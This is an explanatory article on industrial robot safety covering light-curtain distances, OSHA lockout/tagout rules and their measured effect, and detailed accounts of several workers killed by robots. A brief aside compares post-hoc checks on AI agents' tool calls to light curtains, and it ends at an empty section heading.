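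The 2010 edition allowed the lower edge of a detection zone to be up to 300 mm above the floor. DGUV tested this height with 43 schoolchildren aged 14 or over, the youngest group the standard covers, and 41 of them could crawl under the zone. At 250 mm, 30 of 41 could, but at 200 mm only one could. For devices that detect only whole-body access, the new edition sets a limit of 200 mm and allows 300 mm only if a risk assessment justifies it. The test didn't measure how often people crawl under detection zones at work, but a gap that almost every participant could crawl through is hard to defend. Moving the curtain further back wouldn't help, because someone who crawls underneath never triggers a stop.

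### Muting and blanking

A full pallet has to leave the cell without stopping the robot. Designers often allow this through muting, which OSHA defines as deactivating a presence-sensing device during part of the robot's cycle. Typically, sensors on the conveyor detect the approaching pallet and suspend the curtain's stop signal until the pallet has passed. During those seconds, the curtain's distance from the robot offers no protection, and someone could walk in next to the pallet without stopping the robot.

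Designers can reduce this risk by making the opening so narrow that the pallet fills it. They can also require two sensors to respond in the right order, and end the muting after a set time. Without a time limit, a stuck sensor could leave the curtain switched off while everything appears to work normally.

Blanking makes a curtain ignore selected beams, for example where a fixed conveyor passes through it. OSHA requires extra distance when beams are blanked. If the beams of the curtain in the example are 20 mm apart, ignoring one raises the smallest detectable object from 30 mm to 50 mm. For objects between 40 and 55 mm, the 2024 edition sets the reach at 12 × (*d* − 40) + 208 mm, which gives 328 mm instead of 128 mm, so the curtain must stand 200 mm farther back.

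### Brakes that slow with wear

A curtain installed at a safe distance can become too close as the robot's brakes wear. If wear increases the total stopping time in the example from 0.3 s to 0.5 s, a curtain at 608 mm is 320 mm too close, and a worker's hand could reach the arm 0.2 s before it stops. Nobody would notice in daily use, because the robot would still stop every time someone broke a beam.

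Banner Engineering advises adding at least 20% to a manufacturer's stated stopping time to allow for worn brakes. Applied to the 0.24 s of braking in the table, this adds 77 mm, far less than the extra 320 mm needed if the stop slows to 0.5 s. The margin delays the point at which the curtain is too close, but the stopping time still needs to be measured. OSHA describes portable and built-in devices that measure it and can be used to check periodically whether the distance is still large enough. Some presses also have a brake monitor, and the ANSI formula adds time for the normal variation in stopping time that the monitor tolerates.

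### The general timing condition

Rearranging the classic formula turns the distance into a time limit:

*T* ≤ (*S* − *C*) / *K*

The left side is the time needed to detect the person and stop the machine, and the right side is the time the person needs to reach the danger. With the curtain at 608 mm, the person needs (608 − 128) / 1600 = 0.3 s. If detection and stopping also take 0.3 s, the robot stops just as the person reaches the danger. Any safety margin has to come from cautious values for speed, reach and stopping time.

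Like a light curtain, any safeguard that works by detecting and stopping must do both before the harm can occur. Better brakes help by stopping the machine sooner, and moving the curtain farther back helps by giving the machine more time to stop. A fence or locked gate doesn't depend on this timing because it keeps people out while the machine is moving.

Software that checks an AI agent's tool calls only after they have run is like a light curtain. It can interrupt a long series of harmful steps, but a single call that deletes a file or sends a message may finish before any alarm. Holding each risky call until a check is complete works more like a locked gate, but the agent has to wait. Developers can also delay lasting harm, for example by keeping deleted files recoverable for 30 days, which gives a slow check time to work. This doesn't help with a message that someone has already read.

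## Why must a machine be locked out and not merely switched off?

A light curtain or gate switch stops a robot by sending a signal to its control system. Someone who spends two hours inside the cell replacing a gearbox needs more protection than that, because a colleague could reset the robot, a relay could fail, or a raised part could fall. Factories use lockout for this kind of work.

OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the US rule 29 CFR 1910.147, covers servicing and maintenance during which a machine could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. It doesn't apply to construction, farming and a few other industries. Workers must cut the machine off with devices that physically block energy ("energy isolating devices"), such as a disconnect switch, a valve, or a block under a raised part.

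Push buttons and selector switches don't lock out a machine, because they leave the supply connected and a fault or another person can start it again. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989) describes a death that occurred when a worker dusting a control room bumped a switch and the door of an asphalt mixer closed on a colleague. Telling an AI agent to stop without withdrawing its credentials leaves a similar risk.

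### The steps in order

The rule requires six steps in a fixed sequence:

1. Prepare: the worker finds out what kinds of energy the machine uses, how much of each, and how to control them.
2. Shut down: someone turns the machine off by its normal procedure, so that the stop itself doesn't create a new danger.
3. Isolate: workers open every switch and close every valve that connects the machine to its energy sources.
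4. Apply locks: they padlock each of these devices in the off position.
5. Release stored energy: they drain, disconnect or restrain whatever energy is still in the machine.
6. Verify: before starting work, they check that the machine really is cut off.

Workers apply the locks before releasing stored energy because otherwise a colleague could reopen the air valve while someone is draining the line. They verify the isolation last because any earlier step may have gone wrong. A worker may have locked the switch for the neighbouring machine, or a contact inside the correct switch may have welded shut.

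A common test of a lockout is to make sure everyone is clear, press the start button, and then return the controls to off. In a robot cell this test can mislead, because an open gate's interlock keeps the robot from starting even when the worker has locked the wrong switch. A voltage meter at the motor and a gauge on the air line give more direct evidence. If energy could build up again, for example through a leaking valve, the rule requires workers to keep checking until the job is finished or the danger has passed.

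*Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2008) cites a NIOSH review of 152 deaths between 1982 and 1997. In 82% of the incidents, the main failure was that nobody cut off, blocked or drained the energy. In 11%, workers cut it off but didn't lock or tag the switch, and in 7% they didn't check that it was off.

Before returning the machine to service, workers check that it is intact, that no tools are left inside, and that everyone is clear. Each worker then removes the locks they applied. The people who work with the machine or near it must be told that the locks are off before it starts.

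### Three kinds of energy in one cell

In a hypothetical example, a robot stacks boxes on a platform that an air cylinder holds 0.8 m above the floor. The platform and boxes together weigh 300 kg. The robot and a conveyor run on electricity, while compressed air supplies the cylinder and closes the robot's gripper. A worker has to replace a sensor underneath the platform.

| What the worker does | What is now safe | What can still cause injury |
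|---|---|---|
| Cuts only the electricity | The robot and conveyor can't start | The platform still rests on compressed air, and falls if a hose comes off |
| Cuts only the air and drains the line | The gripper can't close | The platform comes down as the air escapes, and the robot can still start |
| Only puts props under the platform | The platform can't fall | The robot, conveyor and gripper can all move |

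Cutting only the electricity is the easiest mistake to make, because the robot stops, the lights go out and the cell looks dead. The raised platform still has about 2,350 joules of gravitational energy (300 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m), and if it fell freely, it would reach the floor at about 4 m/s. Cutting the electricity can also cause movement, because many air valves spring back to a resting position when they lose power. If that position opens the gripper, the robot drops its box.

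The worker should therefore prop the platform before draining the air that holds it up. Under the rule, a block is an isolating device, so placing the props belongs to the third step. The worker then locks the electrical switch and the air valve off and drains the line, and the platform settles onto the props. If nobody had to work underneath, it would be better to lower the platform to the floor first.

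Some electrical energy also remains after the switch is opened, because the electronics that drive a robot's motors contain capacitors, which store charge. A 1,000-microfarad capacitor at 560 volts holds ½ × 0.001 × 560², or about 157 joules, comparable to a defibrillator shock. The worker has to wait for it to discharge and then measure the voltage. According to OSHA, the United Automobile Workers union named capacitors, springs and suspended parts as hazards when it asked for an emergency lockout rule in 1979.

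Employers must write down the lockout procedure for a cell like this one. The only exception is for simple machines that meet eight conditions, including a single energy source, no dangerous stored energy, and no previous accidents from unexpected startup.

### One worker, one lock

Suppose two workers are repairing the cell, and only one has put a lock on the switch. He finishes, sees nobody, and removes his lock while the other worker is still behind the conveyor. Unlike a reset button, a lock of her own would have protected her even if he forgot she was there, because the switch would have stayed off.

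This works only if she keeps the only key, because a spare in the office would let someone else decide that she has finished. The rule requires each lock to identify its owner, and normally only the owner may remove it. If the owner has gone home, the employer may have the lock removed under a documented procedure, but must first verify that the owner is not on site and make all reasonable efforts to contact them. The employer must also make sure the owner knows about the removal before the owner resumes work.

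If 12 people working on a machine with eight isolation points each put a lock on every point, they would need 96 locks. Group lockout reduces this to 20. A coordinator locks the eight points and puts the keys in a box, and each worker puts a personal lock on the box, so nobody can get at the keys until the last worker has removed their lock. The coordinator also has to know who is still exposed.

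The rule requires an orderly handover at shift changes. For example, the incoming worker can attach a lock before the outgoing worker removes theirs. When outside contractors do the work, the two employers must tell each other about their lockout procedures.

### Locks and tags

In tagout, a worker attaches a warning tag instead of a lock to the switch, with a message such as "Do Not Operate". The rule requires tags to stay legible in damp or corrosive places and their fastenings to withstand a pull of at least 50 pounds. But a tag doesn't hold the switch in place, so anyone who misreads or ignores it can turn the power on. The rule also requires employers to teach workers that tags "may evoke a false sense of security".

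Employers may rely on tags if the switch or valve can't take a lock. If it can, they may use tags instead of locks only if they show that their tagout programme is as safe as lockout, which requires additional measures such as removing a valve handle. Since January 1990, employers have had to ensure that new or extensively renovated machines have isolating devices that accept locks.

### The exception for minor servicing

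Lockout takes time, and a worker may need to make a small adjustment many times a day. The rule doesn't cover normal production. It covers servicing during production only if workers have to remove or bypass a guard, or put part of their body into the area where the machine does its work or another danger zone.

OSHA gives the example of a table saw. A worker who adjusts a piece of wood with the guard in place is still doing production work, so the machine-guarding rules apply. A worker who removes the guard to free a jammed piece is servicing the saw and generally has to lock it out. Lockout is not needed if the worker frees the piece with a special tool that keeps hands away from the blade.

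Minor tool changes and adjustments during production are also exempt if they are routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. Changing a robot's suction cups every few hours might qualify, if the employer provides such protection. Climbing into the cell twice a year to free a jammed conveyor would not qualify, because it is neither routine nor repetitive.

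Even routine jobs can be deadly. Bulzacchelli and colleagues' 2008 study covered 592 fatal incidents in manufacturing in which someone failed to control hazardous energy. Workers were cleaning in 16.9% of them and clearing jams in 11.2%. Operators and production workers made up 16.7% of those killed, almost the same share as maintenance and repair workers (17.2%). Bulzacchelli and colleagues point out that the lockout rule requires many production workers to learn only the purpose and use of lockout, and suggest that some need the full training.

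### Work that needs power

A programmer can't drive a robot to new positions if its motors have no power, and a technician can't trace an electrical fault in a dead circuit. The rule allows tests under power. Workers clear away their tools, leave the area and remove their locks before someone switches the machine on to test it. They have to repeat the whole lockout before work continues.

This is practical if everyone can watch from outside the cell. It doesn't help a programmer who needs to stand next to the gripper to see whether it lines up with a part. Low speed and an enabling device protect the programmer instead, but both depend on the robot's control system, which doesn't count as isolation under the rule.

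Some employers argue that modern control systems, with redundant parts that check each other, are as safe as a padlocked switch. OSHA's *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2019), a request for public comment, explains that the agency originally rejected such controls because they could fail through broken components, program errors, interference, power surges or misuse. It also lists benefits that supporters claim, including less downtime and workers' greater willingness to use the controls, which matters for safety because a padlock protects workers only when they use it.

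In 2016, OSHA allowed the steel producer Nucor to use such a system for one task, grinding the rolls of a rolling mill. The machine can restart only with a single key, which stays in a group lockbox while people are working. OSHA found that exposed workers kept control of the key and could check the system by trying to start the machine, and that everyone involved could easily be identified before a restart. It also found that a fault such as a welded relay contact would not cause a critical failure without alerting workers.

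These are sensible tests for any alternative to lockout, because they cover technical faults and mistakes about where people are. An enabling device passes only some of them, because it gives no control to anyone in the cell who isn't holding one.

ANSI's 2016 standard on hazardous energy keeps lockout as the primary method but permits alternatives if the employer first justifies them and assesses the risks. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)*, a guidance page, warns that complying with the standard's 2004 edition does not ensure compliance with the federal rule.

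Part of the legal dispute is about the word "unexpected" in the rule. A federal appeals court interpreted it narrowly in a case involving General Motors, and most later decisions by the commission that reviews OSHA's citations have followed the court, according to Haynes Boone's *OSHA’s Proposed Changes to Lockout Tagout Rule Issued*. The law firm says that deleting the word would make it harder for employers to rely on alternatives that warn workers before a machine starts.

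OSHA proposed the deletion in October 2016. Packaging World's *Comment Period for OSHA’s New Lockout/Tagout Proposal Ends December 5th* (2016) reported that the chair of ANSI's machine-safety committee objected that it threatened the use of new technology. OSHA received about 150 comments against the change and seven in favour, and did not adopt it, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *OSHA Announces Lockout Tagout and Standards Improvement Project Developments* (2019).

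The agency has since moved slowly towards accepting computer-based controls. Its target date for a proposed rule was once August 2024, according to Safety+Health's *Lockout/tagout update now “long-term” action in latest regulatory agenda* (2023), but by July 2026 it was November 2026, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026). In the 2019 request, OSHA asked whether to require a specific performance level for such controls. Such a requirement would help to limit technical faults, but it wouldn't keep a colleague from restarting a machine that looks empty, so a new rule would still need something like the personal lock.

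### When cutting the power is dangerous

The rule requires an orderly shutdown because stopping a machine can create a hazard. As OSHA notes, the ANSI standard's committee also recognised that some equipment needs energy to stay safe.

A robot that lifts steel sheets with an electromagnet drops them if the magnet loses power. A vacuum gripper may hold its load for a while after its pump stops, but leaks eventually release it. In both cases, the operator should set the load down before anyone cuts the power. An arm with an empty gripper can also fall. The brakes that hold it up are often built into the motors, so removing a motor may remove its brake too. The technician should support the arm with a prop or a sling before removing the motor.

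A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if it suddenly loses power. If the robot is treated roughly as a stiff pole of height *h* toppling about its foot, its top hits the floor at √(3*gh*), where *g* is 9.81 m/s². For a robot 1.7 m tall, that is about 7 m/s. Starting from a lean of 2°, the fall takes about a second and a half. Someone who noticed at once could probably step away, but someone kneeling beside the robot with a tool might not. A real robot would probably buckle at the knees, which makes the fall slower but harder to predict.

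For planned maintenance, workers can seat the robot or hang it from a frame, and then lock it out. Unplugging is usually enough for a machine with a power cord, as long as the person doing the work keeps control of the plug. But a walking robot generally carries a battery, so workers have to isolate that too.

Emergencies are harder. If the robot's controls still work, it can crouch before the power goes off. If the controls are the problem, the robot may be more dangerous powered than falling, and people need to be farther away than its height. An emergency stop that only cuts the power therefore suits this robot less well than it suits an arm bolted to the floor.

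### Has the rule saved lives?

In 1989, OSHA predicted that the rule would prevent about 122 deaths, 28,400 injuries causing lost workdays and 31,900 less serious injuries each year. *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2000), OSHA's review of the results, concluded that deaths from unexpected machine movement in the car and steel industries had fallen by 20% to 55%.

That range mixes two measures. The 55% is the total reduction at ten steel companies over seven years, while the 20% is an annual decline reported by the car workers' union for 1989 to 1997, which would compound to 83% over eight years. The review also cites a study of wood-product workers in Maine, in which injured workers were three times less likely than uninjured ones to work somewhere with a lockout programme. But workplaces with such programmes may also be safer in other ways.

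Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration’s control of hazardous energy*, point out further weaknesses. The car industry's figures covered only deaths after the rule, and the steel industry's gave lockout-related deaths only as a share of all deaths. For their own study, they used national death rates from 1980 to 2001. Because death records don't show whether lockout could have prevented a death, they counted all deaths involving machinery in manufacturing. Earlier research suggested that 43–76% of these resulted from uncontrolled energy.

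The death rate barely changed in the 1980s, then fell by 4.59% a year from 1990 to 2001. That decline is weak evidence that the rule worked, because deaths involving machinery fell by 4.53% a year over the same period in construction, which the rule doesn't cover. After adjusting for the economy, the workforce and the general trend, Bulzacchelli and colleagues found no significant effect. Their best estimate was an increase of 0.05 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, or about seven deaths a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.25.

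If OSHA had been right, manufacturing should have had 64 to 113 fewer such deaths each year. Converted into deaths in the same way, the lower end of the study's confidence interval is only about 20 fewer, though some of the alternative models have wider intervals that reach about 40 fewer. The results are therefore compatible with a modest benefit but make the predicted one unlikely. They are not conclusive because the study had only 22 yearly figures and, by its own estimate, a 50–80% chance of detecting an effect as large as OSHA expected.

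OSHA also appears to have overestimated how many deaths six later safety standards would prevent, according to *Assessing the Accuracy of OSHA’s Projections of the Benefits of New Safety* (Seong and Mendeloff, 2004). The errors were especially large for standards that emphasised training. For one electrical standard, OSHA assumed 235 deaths a year before the rule, but Seong and Mendeloff estimated about 135.

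None of this shows that lockout itself is ineffective. Some employers already used it before 1990, and others ignored the rule afterwards. In the 2008 study of fatal incidents, Bulzacchelli and colleagues found that workers definitely hadn't attempted lockout in 58.8% of cases and probably hadn't in another 9.3%. An attempt failed through human error in 5.2%, and a mechanical failure defeated the precautions in 1.2%. The records were unclear for the remaining 25.5%. The share with definitely no attempt fell only slightly after the rule took effect, from 59.6% to 57.2%.

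The study treats the small number of deaths despite lockout as a sign that lockout works. This is plausible, but it depends on how often workers use lockout when nobody dies. Leaving out the unclear cases, workers had not attempted lockout in 403 fatal incidents and had attempted it in 38. If workers attempted lockout in half of all jobs, the risk of death in those jobs would be about a tenth of the risk in the others. If they attempted it in only one job in ten, the risk would be almost the same with or without an attempt. The study had no data on how often workers attempted lockout. It also found its cases by searching accident reports for the keyword "lockout", which investigators may have used mainly when lockout was missing.

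The physical case for lockout is strong, since a motor can't start without energy. There is much weaker evidence that the law has made more people use it. Occupational Health & Safety's *Beyond the Rankings* (2026) reports that lockout was the third most cited OSHA standard in fiscal 2026, with 1,863 violations in the preliminary count. Such counts depend partly on which workplaces inspectors visit, so they can't show how often workers in general skip lockout.

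## What do the records of deaths caused by industrial robots show?

US accident records have no separate code for robots, so researchers have to search written descriptions to find robot deaths. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot had played a part. Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years, or fewer than two a year.

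| Circumstance | Deaths | Share of the 41 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot was stationary, not mobile | 34 | 83% |
| The robot struck the person while moving under its own power | 32 | 78% |
| Running machinery caught or crushed the person | 25 | 61% |
| The description mentions maintenance | 24 | 59% |
| The description mentions a robot cell, cage or curtain | 10 | 24% |

The last two figures are minimums, because many descriptions are short. Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that, but the later descriptions are also fuller. The descriptions of 17 of the 24 maintenance deaths include the type of work, and in 12 of these the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found a similar pattern in Japanese accident records, where robot accidents most often happened after someone entered the robot's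 working area for maintenance or inspection.

Layne believes that the search missed some deaths, since some descriptions might use the word "manipulator" or not identify the machine at all. NIOSH (2017) had earlier announced a count of 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, at least 20 more than Layne found for the same years. The announcement gives no method, so the reason for the difference is unknown. The earlier count may have included some cases that Layne rejected because the word "robot" only described the victim's usual job.

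The number of deaths hardly changed over the period, although worldwide robot installations rose from about 50,000 a year in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. If American factories followed that trend, the risk per robot fell considerably. But Layne doesn't calculate a rate, and nobody recorded how many hours people spent within reach of the robots.

Nonfatal injuries differ somewhat from the deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, resulting in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, resulting in 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. A sensor that detects only a whole person walking in would not prevent most finger amputations, and the study calls for devices that can detect a single hand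 or foot.

An early survey of a Swedish metalworkers' union allows a rough estimate of how often robots caused accidents. Its members worked with about 270 robots, which caused 15 accidents in 30 months, or one a year for every 45 robots. *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982) compared this with one a year for every 50 presses in Japan, where presses had the worst accident record of any machine. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different countries, and robots have changed a great deal since.

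### Seven deaths and seven assumptions

Brief descriptions in a database rarely show why the safeguards failed. Seven deaths have left more detailed accounts, mostly through lawsuits and official investigations:

- Robert Williams, at a Ford plant in Michigan (1979)
- Kenji Urada, at a Kawasaki plant in Japan (1981)
- a die-cast operator in Michigan (1984)
- a warehouse worker in Washington State (2015)
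- Wanda Holbrook, at a car-parts factory in Michigan (2015)
- Regina Elsea, at a car-parts factory in Alabama (2016)
- a robot company's employee at a packing plant in South Korea (2023)

The table sorts the seven deaths by the safety assumption that failed. Most appear in several rows, since a death usually requires more than one failure. The seven are not a representative sample, so a long row doesn't mean that its failure is common.

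| Assumption | It failed | It may have failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody needs to be inside while the power is on | Holbrook, South Korea | Williams, Urada, Elsea |
| 2. A machine standing still will stay still | Warehouse worker, Elsea | South Korea |
| 3. The isolation people rely on is really in place | Holbrook, Elsea | |
| 4. Neighbouring machines cannot enter | Holbrook | Elsea |
| 5. A crossing will be detected in time | Die-cast operator, Holbrook | Williams, warehouse worker, Elsea |
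| 6. The machine can tell a person from a workpiece | | Holbrook, South Korea |
| 7. Someone will notice and be able to stop it | Williams, Urada, die-cast operator, Holbrook, Elsea | |

### 1. Nobody needs to be inside while the power is on

A robot cell can run without people only until something goes wrong, and then someone usually has to go in and deal with it. In a 1981 Japanese survey that Kawaguchi and colleagues cite, 28.7% of replies gave an average of less than 100 hours between robot failures, or at least one failure a week in a factory running 16 hours a day.

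Robert Williams, aged 25, worked with a robotic system that fetched parts from storage racks. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals, he entered the third level of the storage area on 26 January 1979 to investigate a malfunction. The Computer History Museum's *Robot Kills Auto Worker* gives the date as 25 January and says that people considered the robot too slow, and that Williams was getting a part himself when the arm hit his head. In both accounts, he was there because the system wasn't fetching parts as it should, but neither makes clear whether his task required the power to be on.

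His family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury ordered the manufacturer, part of Litton Industries, to pay them $10 million, but the award doesn't show which of their claims about the robot the jury accepted. Litton later paid damages in a settlement and tried to recover them from Ford. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Incorporated* (1989) that Litton could not recover them under an implied contract.

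The man who died in South Korea was there to check whether the robot and its sensors worked properly. The test required power, so lockout would have protected him but also made the test impossible.

### 2. A machine standing still will stay still

Kawaguchi and colleagues describe three Japanese accidents in which a robot started unexpectedly:

- A worker was standing inside a welding station, explaining the robot to two colleagues, when an operator pressed the start button without checking for people.
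- Another climbed onto a conveyor to remove a badly machined part while the loading robot stood still. He probably tripped a switch that set it moving.
- A third had disconnected a machine from its robot in order to adjust it. When he reconnected them, the robot, which had been waiting behind him, extended its arm and crushed him against the machine.

*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) reviews four Japanese deaths, three of which closely match these and are probably the same events.

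A robot can stand still for several reasons, including an emergency stop, a fault or the end of its program. Kawaguchi and colleagues identify two kinds of stop as clearly unsafe: when the robot is waiting for a signal, such as the arrival of a part, and when it is holding a position as part of its program. In both cases it stays in automatic mode and can move without anyone pressing a button, but it may look shut down to a person standing next to it. Faults could also make robots move. One car factory had more than ten unexpected movements a year, caused by failed valves, position sensors and circuit boards as well as by human mistakes.

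The driverless forklift in Washington State had also been waiting, and it restarted once the obstruction in its path was gone. The manufacturer told users to activate the emergency stop before removing an object, according to CDC, but the vehicle didn't enforce this step. Investigators recommended that employers copy such requirements into their own written procedures.

### 3. The isolation people rely on is really in place

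Regina Elsea was 20 and had worked for about three months at Ajin USA, which makes parts for Hyundai and Kia. *Secretary of Labor v. Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, an Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission judge's decision on the company's challenge to OSHA's citations, reconstructs her death from security camera footage and testimony.

On 18 June 2016, a sensor fault stopped a machine in one of the plant's robot cells. Welding dust often collected on these sensors, and workers wiped it off by hand. They could reach some of the sensors from the front of the cell, where a light curtain stopped the robot. They had to enter the cell fully to reach the one Elsea was trying to clear, and no curtain protected them there.

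Ajin's written procedure required everyone entering a cell to put the robots in manual mode, open a gate with an interlock, and hang a personal padlock on it. The padlocks held the gate open, which kept the robots off. Nobody used a padlock that day. Two supervisors and several other workers were already in the cell when Elsea entered. A robot started and crushed her against another machine, about half a metre from one of the supervisors. She died the next morning.

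The company admitted that its lockout procedure would have prevented Elsea's death, but the admission doesn't cover what started the robot. No one can know what Elsea believed, but with two supervisors inside the cell, a new worker could easily have assumed it was safe.

Managers had less reason to assume so. Ajin's staff had emailed them in 2014, 2015 and May 2016 to warn that lockout procedures were being ignored. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, workers entered cells without lockout at least five times in the 15 minutes before the accident, in front of supervisors who did nothing.

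An OSHA inspector walked through the plant in March 2016 and saw nobody skip lockout. A machine operator later testified that word of the visit had spread before the inspector reached the building where Elsea worked, and that everyone was told to be on their best behaviour. Neither the written procedure nor the inspection showed how people normally worked.

Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully violating the lockout rule and had to pay the maximum fine of $500,000 and $1 million in restitution. The separate civil penalties came to more than $1.3 million, according to OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023). In *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016), the U.S. Department of Labor also accused the company of failing to provide safety locks, but the judge threw out that citation.

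### 4. Neighbouring machines cannot enter

Wanda Holbrook was an experienced maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, a factory that made trailer hitches. The line she was working on had six zones, separated by walls that moved up and down. During production, the walls were partly lowered so that robots could pass parts from one zone to the next. To enter a zone, workers pressed a button at its door. This stopped the robots in that zone and raised the walls around it, while the other zones kept running.

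In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan set out the likeliest course of events on 7 July 2015, which both sides accepted:

1. The robot in zone 150 reached over the lowered wall into zone 140 to pick up a hitch. The hitch was out of position, and the robot got stuck with its arm across the wall.
2. Holbrook entered zone 150 through its door. This stopped the zone, but the wall between 150 and 140 couldn't rise because the arm was lying across it.
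3. She needed to be in zone 140 to guide the stuck robot by hand. The rules required her to go out and use that zone's own door, but she climbed over the wall instead. Zone 140 therefore still had power, and the wall on its far side, towards zone 130, stayed down.
4. After she had moved the stuck robot away, the sensors in zone 140 apparently registered an empty place for a hitch, although one was still there. A shift of 4 mm was enough to mislead them.
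5. A robot from zone 130 reached in with a new hitch and crushed her head against the old one.

The fault Holbrook came to fix had therefore also disabled the wall that should have kept her out of zone 140. She had stopped the robot she was working on, but a machine two zones away killed her. Isolating one zone protects people only if they stay in it and the neighbouring robots can't reach it. Within hours of her death, someone reprogrammed the line so that opening any door shut down all the zones involved.

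Her husband's lawsuit described the accident differently at first. Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death* reports his claims that one or more safety devices had failed, that the line violated safety regulations, and that the robot should never have entered zone 140. Both sides later agreed that the false sensor reading was a malfunction, but that the power and the walls had behaved as programmed. The dispute then turned to whether someone should have programmed them differently.

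The finding by Michigan's workplace regulator was narrower. According to CBS News' *Michigan Company Fined In Employee's Death By Robot* (2016), state inspectors (not federal OSHA) concluded that a lockout device could have stopped the machine when Holbrook entered, and they proposed a $7,000 fine.

In 2021, the judge dismissed the claims against Flex-N-Gate, an affiliate of Holbrook's employer, and ruled out ordinary negligence claims because the line's programming counted as part of a product. The product liability claims against Prodomax, which had designed the line, went ahead. Prodomax argued that it could not have foreseen anyone climbing the wall. The judge rejected this argument because the company's engineering manager had testified that the walls were there partly to prevent climbing. When lowered, the wall rose only 94 cm above a raised platform in front of it. The judge did not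 rule that the line was defective, and acknowledged that it may have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect.

### 5. A crossing will be detected in time

The die-cast operator in Michigan was 34 and had 15 years' experience. He had finished a week-long course on the robot less than three weeks before the accident in July 1984. The robot took castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank and placed them in a press, repeating a 27-step cycle about once a minute.

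A safety rail with an interlocked gate guarded the robot, but Sanderson and colleagues found gaps of 81 cm and 48 cm between the ends of the rail and the neighbouring machines. The operator either walked through a gap or climbed over or through the rail. Because he didn't open the gate, the interlock didn't register his entry. No other device could detect a person, so the robot kept working.

The reason he went in is unknown. Investigators found an air hose with him, so he may have been clearing scrap metal off the floor. CDC notes that another employee usually did this job, with the robot on hold. Colleagues had seen the operator near the moving robot before and had warned him.

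The rear of the robot pinned the worker against a steel "safety pole" meant to stop the arm if it moved erratically. Neither he nor the management had realised that the pole could trap someone. It may have protected people outside the rail, but the robot could crush a person inside against it. Sanderson and colleagues recommended against using such poles.

They also compared the case with the four Japanese deaths. In all five, the robot struck an experienced worker from behind and crushed him against other equipment. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that even a slow arm can kill this way, because people don't see it coming and can't move away in time. Leaving enough room for a person between the robot and every fixed object would help even when detection fails.

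### 6. The machine can tell a person from a workpiece

In South Korea, a robot that lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets pressed a man against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest. The first reports said the robot had mistaken him for a box of peppers. The Korea Times (2023) carried this account, which the Yonhap news agency attributed to the police.

A day later, a police official contradicted this. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the official says that the robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes, and that camera footage showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered it. On this account, the robot correctly detected the box but could not detect the person holding it. The Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* reports that police thought human error more likely than a machine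 fault. All these statements were made in the first days of the investigation, so they don't establish the cause.

The sensors in Holbrook's case also monitored parts rather than people. They detected whether a hitch was in place, and the robot responded to their signal even though she was in the way. Sensors of this kind signal when a robot should continue working. A light curtain is safer because it stops the machine whenever anything interrupts its beams, in case it is a person, though some of these stops are unnecessary.

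Better recognition might help in some cases, such as when a robot confuses a person with a box, but there is no evidence that a robot misidentified anything in the other five deaths. Better recognition also wouldn't help a robot whose sensors don't cover the place where the person is standing.

### 7. Someone will notice and be able to stop it

According to Layne, Robert Williams lay undiscovered for 30 minutes while the robot kept working. The Computer History Museum says he died instantly, so a faster response might not have saved him. A faster response could have helped the die-cast operator in Michigan, who died five days after his accident. The worker at the next machine couldn't see him and only went to look after hearing the air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes.

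Freeing him was also difficult. The robot had stalled partway through its movement, but its hydraulics were still driving the arm forward and pressing on his chest. A robot that has stopped moving can therefore still endanger a person it has trapped. Colleagues tried several times to move the robot with its handheld control unit and failed, until the director of manufacturing succeeded with a unit from another robot. Sanderson and colleagues suggested software that reverses the arm when it meets an unexpected obstruction, which one American manufacturer had already developed.

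A robot at Kawasaki's Akashi plant pinned Kenji Urada against another machine, and his colleagues nearby didn't know how to stop it. The local labour authority concluded that workers were not familiar enough with the robots and that the machines were not properly regulated. Accounts disagree about which injury killed him, and it is unclear what barrier, if any, surrounded the robot. The review by Sanderson and colleagues describes a repairman, probably Urada, who climbed over a safety fence while the robot was running. But the plant put man-high fences around its other two robots only after Urada's death, so any earlier barrier was presumably lower.

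Colleagues can be close by and still be too late to save a worker. Elsea's supervisor was within arm's reach of her, and others in the cell could only free her and give first aid.

### Human error as an explanation

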